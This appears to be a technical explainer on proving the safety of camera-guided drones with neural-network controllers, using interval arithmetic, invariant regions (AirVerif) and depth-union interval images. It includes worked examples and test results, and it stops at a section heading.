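# Interval images in reachability analysis of camera-guided vehicles with neural-network controllers

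## The problem: one network, a region of starting positions and infinitely many images

Control engineers use reachability analysis to work out every state a moving system can reach from a given set of starting states. They can use it to prove that a vehicle is safe, because the vehicle cannot hit an obstacle if no state it can reach overlaps one. The calculation is harder when a neural network does the steering, and harder still when the network's only input is a camera image, because the proof must then cover every image the camera could take. One way to cover them is to use interval images, which give each pixel a range of colours instead of a single colour.

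Test driving, the usual alternative to proof, struggles to cover enough situations. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that guaranteeing no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving would take thirty billion miles of tests. Analysing a computer model of the vehicle in a synthetic scene costs far less, but the resulting proof applies only to the model. An earlier paper from the same group, *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023), cites an experiment in which 62.5% of the unsafe simulated runs were also unsafe on a real track and 93.3% of the safe ones stayed safe. These results are encouraging, but a proof about the model cannot account for the remaining differences between the model and the road.

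### The control loop

The vehicle in both papers is a small quadcopter that follows a road. Its control cycle repeats about every 33 milliseconds on the real machine. At the start of each cycle, the drone is at some position s, where its camera takes an image. A neural network maps the image to one of three directions, left, straight or right. A fixed matrix A converts the direction into a velocity u, and the drone flies at that velocity until the sampling period τ ends. Its new position is s + τ·u, where the camera takes the next image.

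In the model, the drone flies straight ahead or 30 degrees to the left or right, at the same speed in each direction. The camera always points along the negative z-axis, so a "turn" moves the drone diagonally without rotating the camera. The model treats the drone as a single point, and nothing else in the scene moves.

Other vision-based vehicles have an extra stage. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* describes a loop in which the perception network only estimates the vehicle's state, and a separate controller turns the estimate into a command. The drone's network maps pixels directly to a direction, so a small change in the image can change the flight path immediately. Two drones that start side by side fly in parallel if they receive the same direction, but if one receives "straight" and the other "left", they end the step about half a step length apart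 (calculated from the 30-degree angle).

### Why sample runs do not settle the question

Nobody knows a vehicle's starting position exactly, so the proof begins from an initial region, the set of positions from which the vehicle may start. In most of the drone tests, this region is a cube one centimetre on a side. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, note that such a set can also represent localisation error, the error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. The reachable set is every state the vehicle can reach from the initial region in a given number of steps.

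Simulating the loop from a sample of starting points can reveal crashes but can't rule them out for a whole region, because each run tests only one point and even a one-centimetre cube contains infinitely many. For example, the network may output "straight" at two sample points a millimetre apart but "left" on a thin strip of positions between them, where a single pixel looks different. Training the network does not prevent this.

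Simulation can find common crashes quickly, but it is a poor way to rule out rare ones. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues ran a simulator for 30 minutes on each of nine scenes. It divided the initial region into pieces, drew a random start in each, and first tried the starts where the network's output pointed most directly at an obstacle. It found no collisions in seven of the scenes. A search over whole regions of positions found between one and twelve collisions in each of those seven, taking between 27 seconds and about 12 minutes to find the first. In the other two scenes, where collisions were common, the simulator found its first collision within a second and found 23 and 15 in total, against 8 and 3 for the region search.

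Ruling them out requires the reachable set, which is intractable to compute exactly in general. Engineers instead compute an overapproximation, a set that contains every state the vehicle can reach and usually some it cannot. A method is sound if its computed set never leaves out a reachable state. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) state in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that if the overapproximation stays inside the safe set at all times, so does the real vehicle.

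An overapproximation that touches an obstacle does not prove that the vehicle can collide with it. The collision may be spurious, meaning that no real trajectory contains it. Analysts usually respond with refinement, in which they split the region into smaller pieces and compute a tighter result on each. The difficulty is in making a sound result tight enough to be useful, since the set of all positions in space is a sound answer to every reachability question.

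### Interval arithmetic and bound propagation

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. If a lies in [1, 2] and b in [3, 5], then a + b lies in [4, 7]. The lowest value of a − b comes from the lowest a and the highest b, and the highest value from the reverse, so a − b lies in [1 − 5, 2 − 3] = [−4, −1]. Multiplying by a negative constant swaps the two ends of a range. An increasing function needs to be evaluated only at the two ends.

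Each of these rules is exact on its own, but chains of them are sound without being exact. For example, if x is in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The rule treats the two x's as independent, so it allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1. Nearly all the overestimation in this subject comes from losing dependencies like this.

How the analyst writes a formula can therefore change the computed interval. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, compare two forms of the same function, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. For x in [−1, 1], the first form gives [0, 4], which is exact. The second gives [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + 1 = [−1, 4], which includes negative values that a square cannot take.

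Splitting the input into smaller intervals reduces the error. For x − x, the halves [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] each give [−0.5, 0.5], so one cut halves the error, and further cuts shrink it towards zero. However, each extra piece requires another calculation, and a box in several dimensions needs many pieces.

Bound propagation applies the same idea to a neural network, layer by layer. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The addition and scaling rules are enough to bound the weighted sum. ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying ReLU to the two ends of the input interval gives the ends of the output interval.

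A network with one input and two neurons is enough to see this work. Let x lie in [0, 1], and let

h1 = ReLU(2x − 1), h2 = ReLU(1 − 2x), y = h1 + h2.

The sum inside each neuron lies in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges puts y in [0, 2]. The true range of y is [0, 1], because the two neurons are never active together. The first is positive only when x is above 0.5 and the second only when x is below 0.5. If the vehicle turned whenever y went above 1.5, this analysis would report a turn as possible when it cannot happen.

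Splitting the interval at x = 0.5 removes the error in this example. The first neuron is zero on [0, 0.5], the second is zero on [0.5, 1], and y lies in [0, 1] on both halves.

The bound can also be tightened without cutting the input range. CROWN, the network verifier that Jafarpour and colleagues use, bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. For a sum z in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = 2x − 1 gives h1 ≤ x, and substituting z = 1 − 2x gives h2 ≤ 1 − x. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, which is exact because the x and the −x cancel. Constant bounds don't include x, so they miss this cancellation. On real networks the result is rarely exact, but Jafarpour and colleagues point out that the lines fit more closely as the input range gets smaller, so small regions help here too.

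### When the network reads the state directly

For some vehicles, the proof needs little more than this machinery. Harapanahalli and colleagues analyse a car-like vehicle whose state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Its network takes these four numbers through two layers of 100 ReLU neurons and outputs the applied force and the angle of the front wheels. They trained the network to imitate a planner that steers the vehicle to the origin while avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 2 centred at (4, 4).

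The initial region is a box in those four numbers. Both position coordinates lie in [7.95, 8.05], the heading is within 0.005 radians of −2π/3, and the speed lies in [1.995, 2.005]. Bound propagation can pass this box directly through the network to get a range of forces and wheel angles. The dynamics then carry the box forward, and the network takes in the new box 0.25 seconds later. Harapanahalli and colleagues follow the vehicle for 1.25 seconds this way and plot 100 simulated trajectories against the computed set.

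The analysis can also lose the connection between the network's output and the vehicle's state, as it does between the two x's in x − x. Suppose a vehicle moves along a line, starting in the box [−1, 1], and its controller sets its velocity to −0.5x, which steers it toward zero. Over that box, the controller's outputs fill the range [−0.5, 0.5]. An analysis that keeps only this range must allow a vehicle at x = 1 to receive +0.5, so the box grows even though every real vehicle is moving inward. Jafarpour and colleagues describe such methods as treating the controller as an adversary. The toolbox method avoids much of this problem by moving each face of the box separately, using bounds on the network's output for states on that face alone. At x = 1 the output is −0.5, so the face moves inward and the box shrinks.

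Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the tightest box around a function's outputs is no wider than the input box's width times the function's Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the outputs can change as the inputs change. So when a network reads the state, a small enough initial region guarantees a small true range of outputs for a single evaluation, though the computed box can be wider than the tightest one.

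### When the network reads a camera

The drone's network receives only a camera image of 49 by 49 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 7,203 numbers in total. The initial region is a box in three position coordinates, so the analysis has to turn that box into a set of images before bound propagation can start.

Letting every colour value range from 0 to 255 would be sound, but the resulting set holds 256 to the power 7,203 images, a number with more than 17,000 digits, and almost all of them are coloured noise that no camera in the scene would take. A network evaluated on the whole set could output any direction. A useful set has to be derived from the geometry of the scene, by tracing how a position becomes an image.

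Both drone papers use the pinhole camera model from computer graphics. Light from the scene passes through a tiny hole and forms an upside-down image on a film behind it. Graphics programs avoid the flip by drawing on an imaginary canvas in front of the hole, at the same distance as the film. This distance is the focal length l. Five numbers describe the camera: the focal length, the width and height of the canvas, and its width and height in pixels.

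The scene is a list of triangles. Each corner of a triangle, called a vertex, has a position and a colour. The model has no lamps, shadows, reflections or sensor noise. With the camera at position (xp, yp, zp), the scene is drawn as follows.

1. Clipping. The program discards every triangle that lies outside the camera's field of view, a pyramid that starts at the hole and passes through the edges of the canvas. It cuts triangles that lie partly inside, and gives the new vertices colours blended from the old ones.

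2. Projection. A vertex at (x0, y0, z0) lies x0 − xp to the side of the camera and zp − z0 in front of it. By similar triangles, its image falls l(x0 − xp)/(zp − z0) from the centre of the canvas. The vertical coordinate works in the same way.

3. Finding the pixel. Dividing by the width of a pixel, pw, and rounding down gives the pixel's column:

   column = floor( l(x0 − xp) / (pw(zp − z0)) ).

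   The row has the same formula with y in place of x and the pixel's height in place of its width.

4. Colouring. The program joins the top-left corners of the three pixels that hold the vertices, and colours every pixel whose centre lies inside the resulting triangle. Each colour is a weighted average of the vertex colours, with more weight for nearer vertices. Where the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and the red values are 200, 100 and 0, the pixel's red value is 125. The same weights give the pixel a depth, an estimate of how far away the surface is.

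5. Choosing the nearest. Where several triangles cover one pixel, the triangle with the smallest depth at that pixel supplies the colour. If two depths are equal, the triangle that comes earlier in the list wins. Pixels that no triangle covers get the background colour.

### What one pixel covers

The formula in step 3 also gives the size of the patch of scene that one pixel covers, calculated here for the drone's camera from its published data. The canvas is 0.9872 inches (25.07 mm) wide, so each of its 49 columns is 0.512 mm wide. Dividing by the focal length of 35 mm gives 0.0146, so one pixel covers about 1.46 cm of width for every metre of distance, or 14.6 cm at ten metres. The canvas is shorter than it is wide but has the same number of pixels in each direction, so each pixel covers less height, about 1.09 cm per metre.

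These pixels are coarse compared with a one-centimetre initial region. If the drone moves one centimetre sideways, a vertex ten metres away shifts by about 0.07 of a pixel, so about 7% of vertices scattered evenly over the canvas would change column. At one metre, the shift is 0.68 of a pixel, and about two-thirds would change. Most of the image therefore stays the same across the region when the scene is far away. But a scene with several hundred vertices in view will still have dozens of changes, and nearby obstacles, which matter most for a collision, change the most.

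The changes are also abrupt. With the camera at (0.1, 4.5, 194.4), a vertex at (2, 6, 180) is 14.4 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the right. Step 3 gives 1.9/(14.4 × 0.01462) = 9.02, so the vertex falls in column 9. If the camera moves 6 mm to the right, the result drops to just under 9.00 and rounds down to 8, so this corner of the triangle jumps one whole pixel. Any pixel that the triangle no longer covers changes directly from the triangle's colour to the colour of whatever lies behind it.

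The limit from the car-like vehicle fails here because a pixel can jump from 0 to 255 over an arbitrarily small movement. The mapping from position to image therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and shrinking the initial region does not by itself narrow the set of images. If a region a tenth of a millimetre wide straddles such a jump, the interval for that pixel must still cover the full range. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues contrast this with lidar, which measures distances with laser light and gives readings that change continuously with position.

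The rounding also helps, because the image does not change between jumps. Infinitely many positions therefore produce the same 7,203 numbers, and the network must output the same direction for all of them.

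## Dividing the region exactly: positions that see the same image

AirVerif, the verification tool Habeeb and colleagues presented in their 2023 paper, uses these shared images. They call a set of positions an invariant region if the camera captures exactly the same image from every position in it. Dividing the initial region into invariant regions reduces infinitely many starting points to a finite list of cases, and running the network once for each case gives the vehicle's direction. The answers are exact, but the list can get very long, and interval images were introduced later to avoid this problem.

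### The invariant region of one triangle

Because the renderer moves each vertex to the corner of its pixel, the image of a triangle wholly in view depends only on which pixels contain its vertices. The camera can move without changing the image as long as no vertex crosses into another pixel.

For a vertex (x0, y0, z0) in column a, the camera position (x, y, z) must satisfy

a ≤ l(x0 − x) / (pw(z − z0)) < a + 1.

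The vertex is in front of the camera, so z − z0 is positive and both sides can be multiplied by it. Rearranging gives

x0 − (a + 1)(pw/l)(z − z0) < x ≤ x0 − a(pw/l)(z − z0).

The pixel's row gives a matching pair of limits on y. Three vertices give twelve inequalities, all linear in the camera's position, so the region they enclose has flat faces.

The vertex at (2, 6, 180) in the earlier example belongs to a triangle that Habeeb and colleagues use as an illustration, with its other vertices at (−1, 6, 180) and (2, 1, 180). The camera is at (0.1, 4.5, 194.4). The figures here are calculated for the drone's 49-by-49 camera, with columns counted from the centre of the canvas. The left-hand vertex stays in column −6 while the camera's x is between 0.053 and 0.263, and the two right-hand vertices stay in column 9 while x is between −0.105 and 0.105. Both conditions hold only when x is between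 0.053 and 0.105. The rows limit y to between 4.449 and 4.589 in the same way. At this distance, the invariant region is therefore a rectangle 5.2 cm wide and 14.1 cm high.

Habeeb and colleagues describe the full region as a frustum, a pyramid with its top cut off. The camera positions that keep a single vertex in the same pixel form a pyramid with its tip at that vertex, because a pixel covers less of the scene close up and leaves the camera less room to move. The triangle's region is the overlap of three such pyramids. Its depth is limited because the triangle looks larger as the camera gets closer, and its vertices eventually spread into other pixels. In the example, the rectangle disappears when the camera comes within 13.92 metres of the triangle or moves beyond 14.66 metres, so the region is about 74 cm deep.

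### Whole scenes and clipped edges

For the image to stay the same in a scene with many triangles, every vertex in view must stay in view and in the same pixel, and every vertex out of view must stay out of view. Triangles that lie partly in view need extra conditions, because clipping creates new vertices that slide along the triangle's sides as the camera moves. A side that crosses the top, bottom, left or right plane of the field of view must keep crossing it, with the crossing point in the same pixel, and a side that does not cross a plane must not start to.

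The conditions don't include depth, although depth determines which triangle is visible at a pixel. Triangles wholly in view don't need a depth condition, because if the camera moves 2 mm forward, every surface gets 2 mm nearer and the order from near to far stays the same.

When a triangle is clipped, the new vertex's blended colour and depth can change as the vertex moves, even within one pixel. The published conditions restrict only which pixel the vertex is in, and the proof that the images are identical does not cover changes in colour or depth. The claim seems to hold when each clipped triangle has a single colour and no other surface is at almost the same depth, but otherwise it would need another condition.

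### The lidar partition that came before

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) had already divided a vehicle's positions by what its sensor detects. The vehicle is a robot that moves on a flat floor among straight-edged obstacles and carries a lidar whose beams point in fixed directions. In each region, every beam keeps hitting the same obstacle edge. Regions with constant readings would be of little use because lidar readings change continuously. Within a region, each reading is an affine function of the robot's position, that is, a sum of fixed multiples of the coordinates plus a constant.

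To find the borders, the method draws a line from each obstacle corner backwards along each beam direction until it meets another obstacle. When the robot crosses one of these lines, a beam passes the corner and hits a different edge. With 8 corners and 8 beams, the lines divide the floor into 111 regions. With 12 corners and 298 beams, there are 142,487 regions, which took 87 seconds to compute.

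The readings still vary inside each region, so Sun and colleagues have to analyse the network over a set of inputs. Their solver works out which ReLU neurons can be active together. For a network with two hidden layers and 182 neurons, this took about three and a half hours for a single region. AirVerif has only one image per region, so it can run the network on that image and needs no such analysis.

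### Cutting up a region

AirVerif relies on two existing programs for the geometry. Z3 is a solver that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, and the Parma Polyhedra Library computes with flat-sided solids. To divide a region R, AirVerif repeats these steps:

1. Z3 returns any position in R that no earlier piece covers.
2. The library computes the invariant region around that position, and AirVerif stores the part inside R together with its image.
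3. AirVerif adds a constraint that excludes this part from the next search.

The loop ends when Z3 proves that no position is left. This must happen eventually, because there are finitely many vertices and pixels, and so finitely many ways for the vertices to fall into the pixels.

A small example of the loop uses a flat square of positions facing the single triangle, with x from 0.10 to 0.11, y from 4.45 to 4.46 and z fixed at 194.4. If Z3 first returns a position with x = 0.102, the rectangle calculated above covers the square up to x = 0.105. Z3 must then return a position with a larger x, such as x = 0.108. From that position, the two right-hand vertices fall in column 8, and the new invariant region covers the rest of the square. Z3 finds no more positions, so the loop divides the square into two pieces.

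### Following the pieces to the target

CheckSafety, the plain version of the search, handles one piece at a time. It renders the image, runs the network and converts the output into a velocity u. Every position in the piece moves by the same τ·u, so the piece keeps its shape as it moves to its new location, called its post region. AirVerif then takes the convex hull of the piece and its post region, the smallest solid without dents that contains both, which is the space the piece sweeps through. If any triangle in the scene touches this hull, the search returns "unsafe". Otherwise AirVerif removes whatever has passed the target plane and divides the remainder again, since the camera now has a new view.

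The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the drone can fly in only three directions. Habeeb and colleagues therefore wrote another version, AbstractCheckSafety, which groups the pieces that produce the same network output. It takes the convex hull of each group and moves the hull as a unit, so each region leads to at most three others. The hull is an overapproximation because it may also contain positions between the pieces, where the network would choose a different direction, so the collisions the algorithm finds may be spurious.

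When a hull hits an obstacle, AirVerif checks the pieces inside the hull separately. It takes the part of a piece that would hit the obstacle, moves it back by one step and keeps only what overlaps the pieces of the previous group. It repeats this back to the initial region. If any starting position remains, the collision is real and AirVerif reports "unsafe". Otherwise, the collision is spurious and the search continues.

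### When the answers are exact

Habeeb and colleagues prove that both the plain and the grouped search return "safe" if and only if every trajectory from the initial region is safe. This holds for the plain search because the pieces cover the region without adding positions, each piece moves by a single known vector, and its hull contains only points that the piece passes through. The grouped search does add positions, but it traces each collision back to the start, so the added positions don't change the answer.

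The proofs depend on a simple model of the vehicle, in which the camera always points the same way. Rotation would add three angles to the three position coordinates, though Habeeb and colleagues expect the method to carry over if the angle turned in a step does not depend on the drone's position. The vehicle must also get closer to the target by at least some fixed distance in every step, or the search might never end. The model drone meets this requirement because flying 30 degrees to one side still gives 87% of the forward progress of flying straight.

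The scene must also stay still, since a moving obstacle would change the image seen from a fixed position. For more complicated dynamics, Habeeb and colleagues suggest overapproximating the post region, which would keep the method sound but could produce spurious collisions. Camera noise looks harder to add because it could produce different images from the same position, and invariant regions depend on each position having only one image.

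### The drone tests

The tests used 17 scenes of a road with tree-like obstacles. The smallest had 24 vertices and 36 edges, and the largest, env8, had 786 of each. The drone started in a one-centimetre cube, except in one run described below, and had to cross a plane 9.5 metres ahead. Habeeb and colleagues stopped the plain search after 30 minutes and set no overall time limit for the grouped search. The table gives 11 of the 18 runs.

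| Scene | Edges | Answer | Plain search | Grouped search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| env1 | 36 | safe | 54 s | 2 min 58 s |
| env3 | 39 | safe | 3 min 42 s | 3 min 15 s |
| env4 | 66 | safe | no answer | 4 min |
| env5 | 186 | safe | no answer | 18 min 16 s |
| env12 | 313 | safe | no answer | 40 min 9 s |
| env7 | 636 | safe | no answer | 27 min 38 s |
| env8, quarter of a cube | 786 | safe | no answer | 16 min |
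| env15 | 57 | unsafe | 4 s | 57 s |
| env16 | 78 | unsafe | 5 min 34 s | 1 min 3 s |
| env17 | 171 | unsafe | 3 min 10 s | 2 min 50 s |
| env8, another start | 786 | unsafe | 1 min 9 s | over 45 min 20 s |

The plain search found a collision in all seven unsafe runs but finished only two of the eleven safe ones. It can find a crash quickly because it follows one piece all the way to the target before generating the next image. In env15, the first path it tried ended in a collision. A safety proof has to cover every path, and in env4, which has only 66 edges, the search ran out of time after completing 86 paths.

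The grouped search gave an answer in all 18 runs. Its times generally rose with the number of edges, but env12 took longer than env7 despite having about half as many edges, so the layout of the scene evidently matters too.

Habeeb and colleagues gave Z3 three minutes for each call. In env8, it ran out of time on the one-centimetre cube before finding all the images, so they split the cube and reported a proof for a piece measuring 0.5 by 0.5 by 1 cm, a quarter of the original volume. Z3 also ran out of time from another starting cube in env8. This time they continued with the images they had and found a collision. That result is valid because each piece in the partial list is genuine. If they had found no collision, the missing pieces could still have contained one.

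### Why the number of regions explodes

The number of pieces grows quickly, as a rough count shows. Suppose a thousand vertices are scattered at random across the drone's view, all ten metres away. Each pixel covers 14.6 by 10.9 cm at that distance, so about 68 vertices change column as the camera crosses a one-centimetre cube from side to side, and about 92 change row as it crosses from bottom to top. Moving one centimetre forward adds about 25 more changes, so about 185 pixel boundaries cut the cube.

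These boundaries run in two main directions, so they form a grid. In a slice of the cube at one depth, 68 cuts one way and 92 the other make 69 × 93 = 6,417 rectangles. The full cube contains more regions because some boundaries cross each other at different depths. Real scenes should have somewhat fewer regions, since vertices on the same wall or kerb often line up. But AirVerif also counts vertices hidden behind other objects, so it separates some positions whose images are identical.

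Both sets of cuts grow in proportion to the number of vertices, so doubling the vertices gives about four times as many rectangles. Halving the distance has the same effect. Finer images increase the number even more. Habeeb and colleagues illustrate their method with a camera of 1920 by 1080 pixels. At that resolution, a typical vertex crosses two or three boundaries in each direction within one centimetre, and the same slice would have about 5.4 million rectangles.

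By the same rule, a slice half a centimetre wide and high has about a quarter as many rectangles, which fits the result for env8. However, it takes four such slices to cover the original cube, so splitting makes each solver problem smaller but does little to reduce the total number of regions.

In 2024, Habeeb and colleagues reported that AirVerif had spent more than nine hours on a scene with 5,187 edges and found only 22 invariant regions, still an incomplete set. AirVerif is probably slow partly because of how it excludes the regions it has already found. A position is outside a flat-sided solid if it lies beyond at least one face, so Z3 has to choose such a face for every earlier region at once. Grouping the regions does not avoid this work, because AirVerif has to find them all first. In the 2023 paper, Habeeb and colleagues suggested that interval images might remove the need to list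 the regions.

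## Building an interval image from a region

An interval image has the same grid of pixels as an ordinary image, but each pixel has a range for each of red, green and blue. For the drone's camera, each of the 7,203 numbers becomes an interval such as [0, 255] or [120, 140]. Habeeb and colleagues introduced interval images in 2024 to describe every view from a region without listing them one by one. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, group interval images with invariant regions as geometric methods. Both start from the known shape of the scene, whereas another family of methods trains a generative model to imitate the camera.

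### The images an interval image allows

An interval image represents every ordinary image whose numbers all lie in the matching intervals. Each number can take any value in its interval, regardless of the others. For example, if an image had only two numbers, both integers, with intervals [0, 1] and [5, 7], the interval image would represent 2 × 3 = 6 images.

Taking the smallest and largest values of each number across a set of images gives an interval image, which Habeeb and colleagues call the canonical interval image. It is the tightest interval image that contains the whole set, because the ranges of any such image must include both values. A sound method may therefore give wider ranges, but not narrower ones.

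Suppose the single triangle from the previous section is red on a white background, and the camera can be anywhere in the same square of positions, where x runs from 0.10 to 0.11. The square has two invariant regions, so the camera can take only two different images. The triangle covers 240 pixels when x is below about 0.105 and 224 pixels when x is larger.

For the 49-by-49 camera, 209 pixels are red in both images and 2,146 are white in both (counts calculated for this report). The other 46 change. The 31 in column 8 are red only when x is small, and the 15 along the triangle's slanted side are red only when x is large.

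Red is (255, 0, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255), so the red value is 255 at every pixel. The canonical interval image has exact colours at 2,355 pixels. At the 46 changing pixels, green and blue both have the range [0, 255]. The camera can take only two different images, but these 92 ranges allow 256^92, a 222-digit number.

### How this differs from a robustness test

Researchers already used ranges of pixel values to test robustness, that is, whether a small change to one picture can change a network's answer. A typical test widens every pixel value by the same amount, so with a limit of 5, a value of 130 becomes [125, 135]. Unlike the resulting set, which is centred on the original picture, the interval image of a region has no central picture, and its ranges can be wide at one pixel and a single value at the next.

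A robustness range would be useless for the red triangle. A range around the image with 240 red pixels would have to include the other image, in which some green values rise from 0 to 255. The limit on change would therefore be 255 at every pixel, which allows every possible image.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make the same objection more generally in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They argue that a slight change in camera angle could alter every pixel, and that uniform limits wide enough to cover it would be "vacuously loose". Durand, Kouvaros and colleagues also say, in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, that limits on pixel changes cover only a small part of what can happen to an image.

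The two uses share a format, so a verifier designed for robustness tests can also evaluate a network on an interval image. Computing the ranges is the new step. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as upstream of robustness verification, because it establishes which images the camera can produce before any network processes them. The paper uses the broader term "abstract image" for a set of images described by constraints on the pixels. An interval image is the simplest kind, in which each constraint is a range for a single number.

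### Three ways to compute the ranges

The most direct method is to find every image the camera can produce from the region and record each pixel's smallest and largest values. This gives the canonical interval image, but it requires the full list of invariant regions, which AirVerif could not finish computing for large scenes.

Working on one triangle at a time avoids listing the invariant regions for the whole scene. A single triangle has few different images from a small region, because only its three vertices can cross into other pixels. For a triangle ten metres from the drone's camera and a one-centimetre cube of positions, the rough count from the previous section gives about 1.5 images on average. A thousand triangles then need about 1,500 images in total. Doubling the number of triangles doubles that total but roughly quadruples the number of invariant regions for the whole scene.

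The next step is to combine the triangles' separate results into one image. The simplest way is to take the union at each pixel, meaning the smallest range that contains the ranges from all the triangles. For example, the union of [0, 10] and [200, 255] is [0, 255]. This is sound because the union contains the range of whichever triangle supplies the pixel's colour. It is also very loose, since a red tree hidden behind a grey wall widens the ranges of the wall's pixels to include red.

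The background makes the plain union even looser. When the program draws a triangle alone, it gives the background colour to every pixel the triangle misses. The union therefore includes the background colour at every pixel that at least one triangle misses, which is almost all of them. With a white background, the upper end of nearly every range would be 255.

Habeeb and colleagues instead track depth and leave out triangles certain to be hidden, an operation they call a depth-union. In the 5,187-edge scene where AirVerif had failed, their program computed an interval image for the whole starting cube in three minutes.

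### The depth-union algorithm

The algorithm assigns each pixel of each triangle a depth interval, the range of distances at which the triangle may lie behind that pixel as the camera moves through the region. It processes each triangle in five steps.

1. It divides the region into the invariant regions of that triangle alone. Within each one, the triangle always has the same outline on the canvas.

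2. It bounds the depth of each vertex. This depth is zp − z0, so the smallest and largest zp in the invariant region give the two ends of the vertex's depth interval.

3. It bounds the depth at each pixel whose centre lies inside the outline. The renderer's weights for that pixel blend the three lower ends into one lower end, and the three upper ends into one upper end. The pixel also gets the triangle's colour.

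4. It gives all other pixels the background colour and the depth interval [∞, ∞].

5. It takes the union of these results over the triangle's invariant regions, for the colours and the depths.

The program then combines the triangles, one pixel at a time.

6. It finds m, the smallest upper end among all the triangles' depth intervals at that pixel.

7. It keeps every triangle whose depth interval starts at or below m.

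8. It takes the union of the colour ranges of the triangles it kept.

The triangle that supplies m is never farther away than m. A triangle whose depth interval starts beyond m is therefore always behind that triangle, and its colour cannot reach the camera.

Step 3 gives narrow depth intervals when the region is small. Suppose the region is 1 cm deep and a triangle's vertices have depths of 10 to 10.01 metres, 12 to 12.01 and 14 to 14.01. At a pixel with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the lower end of the depth interval is 5 + 3 + 3.5 = 11.5 metres and the upper end is 11.51. This interval is also 1 cm wide because the weights add up to 1. Before the union in step 5, no pixel's depth interval for a triangle wholly in view can be wider than the invariant region is deep.

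When a triangle extends out of view, clipping creates new vertices that move with the camera. The algorithm collects all the positions a new vertex can take as the camera moves within the invariant region. It then computes the smallest and largest differences between any camera position in the region and any of these vertex positions. The resulting bounds are sound but can be loose, because they include pairs of camera and vertex positions that never occur together.

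The ground in front of the drone shows how much this can add. With the camera 1.5 metres above flat ground, the bottom edge of its view meets the ground 5.62 metres ahead. If the camera moves 1 cm forward, this point also moves 1 cm forward, so its depth stays the same. The algorithm treats the two positions as independent, as interval arithmetic does with the two occurrences of x in x − x, so it gives the point a depth interval 2 cm wide.

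### Two triangles and two pixels

Habeeb and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a red triangle in front of a green one, on a white canvas of 10 by 10 pixels. From the chosen region, the red triangle has four different images and the green one has two. The table gives the ranges at two pixels after step 5, and the final interval image.

| Pixel | Range | Red triangle | Green triangle | Interval image |
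|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | red | [255, 255] | [0, 255] | [255, 255] |
| | green | [0, 0] | [255, 255] | [0, 0] |
| | blue | [0, 0] | [0, 255] | [0, 0] |
| | depth | [10, 10.5] | [20, ∞] | |
| (8, 3) | red | [255, 255] | [0, 255] | [0, 255] |
| | green | [0, 255] | [255, 255] | [0, 255] |
| | blue | [0, 255] | [0, 255] | [0, 255] |
| | depth | [10, ∞] | [20, ∞] | |

The red triangle covers pixel (6, 3) in all four of its images. Its depth interval there is [10, 10.5] in two images and [10, 10.3] in the other two, so the union is [10, 10.5]. The green triangle covers the pixel in only one of its two images, at a depth of 20 to 20.5. In the other image the depth is infinite, so the union is [20, ∞].

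The smallest upper end at this pixel is 10.5. The green triangle starts at 20, so the algorithm drops it and the pixel stays pure red. The plain union would have kept both triangles and given the pixel [0, 255] in all three colours, even though the camera sees only red there.

At pixel (8, 3), the red triangle appears in two of its four images and the green triangle in one of its two. Neither is certain to cover the pixel, so both depth intervals end at infinity and m is infinite. The algorithm keeps both triangles, and the union of their colours is [0, 255] in each of the red, green and blue channels.

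This range allows all 16.8 million colours, including black and blue, which the camera never sees at that pixel. It may still be the tightest range possible. If both triangles miss the pixel from some camera position, the camera can see red, green or white there, and the smallest ranges that contain those three colours are [0, 255] in every channel. If one of the triangles always covers the pixel, white never appears and the tightest range for the blue channel would be [0, 0].

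Li and colleagues describe a similar effect in scenes made of coloured blobs instead of triangles. If several blobs of different colours could be nearest, the pixel's upper bound may be white even though no blob is white.

### Why the ranges leave nothing out

Habeeb and colleagues prove that the interval image contains every image the camera can take from the region. The proof considers an arbitrary pixel in an arbitrary image taken from the region.

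For any camera position p in the region and any pixel in the image from p, the renderer takes the pixel's colour from the triangle t that has the smallest depth, d, at that pixel.

The position p lies in one of t's invariant regions. The program recorded t's colour for that region, and step 5 can only widen the range, so the colour lies in t's colour range. The depths of t's vertices, measured from p, lie in the intervals from step 2. The renderer blends these depths with nonnegative weights, so raising a vertex's depth can't lower the result. Therefore d lies between the blended lower and upper ends.

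Step 7 would discard t only if some other triangle's depth interval ended before t's began. Seen from p, that triangle would be nearer than t, but t is the nearest triangle at that pixel. So step 7 keeps t, and the final range includes its colour.

The argument also covers pixels where the camera sees only background. The renderer treats a triangle that misses a pixel as having the background colour and infinite depth there. If every triangle misses the pixel when viewed from p, the upper end of every depth interval is infinite, so step 7 keeps all the triangles and the union includes the background colour.

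### Triangles with blended colours

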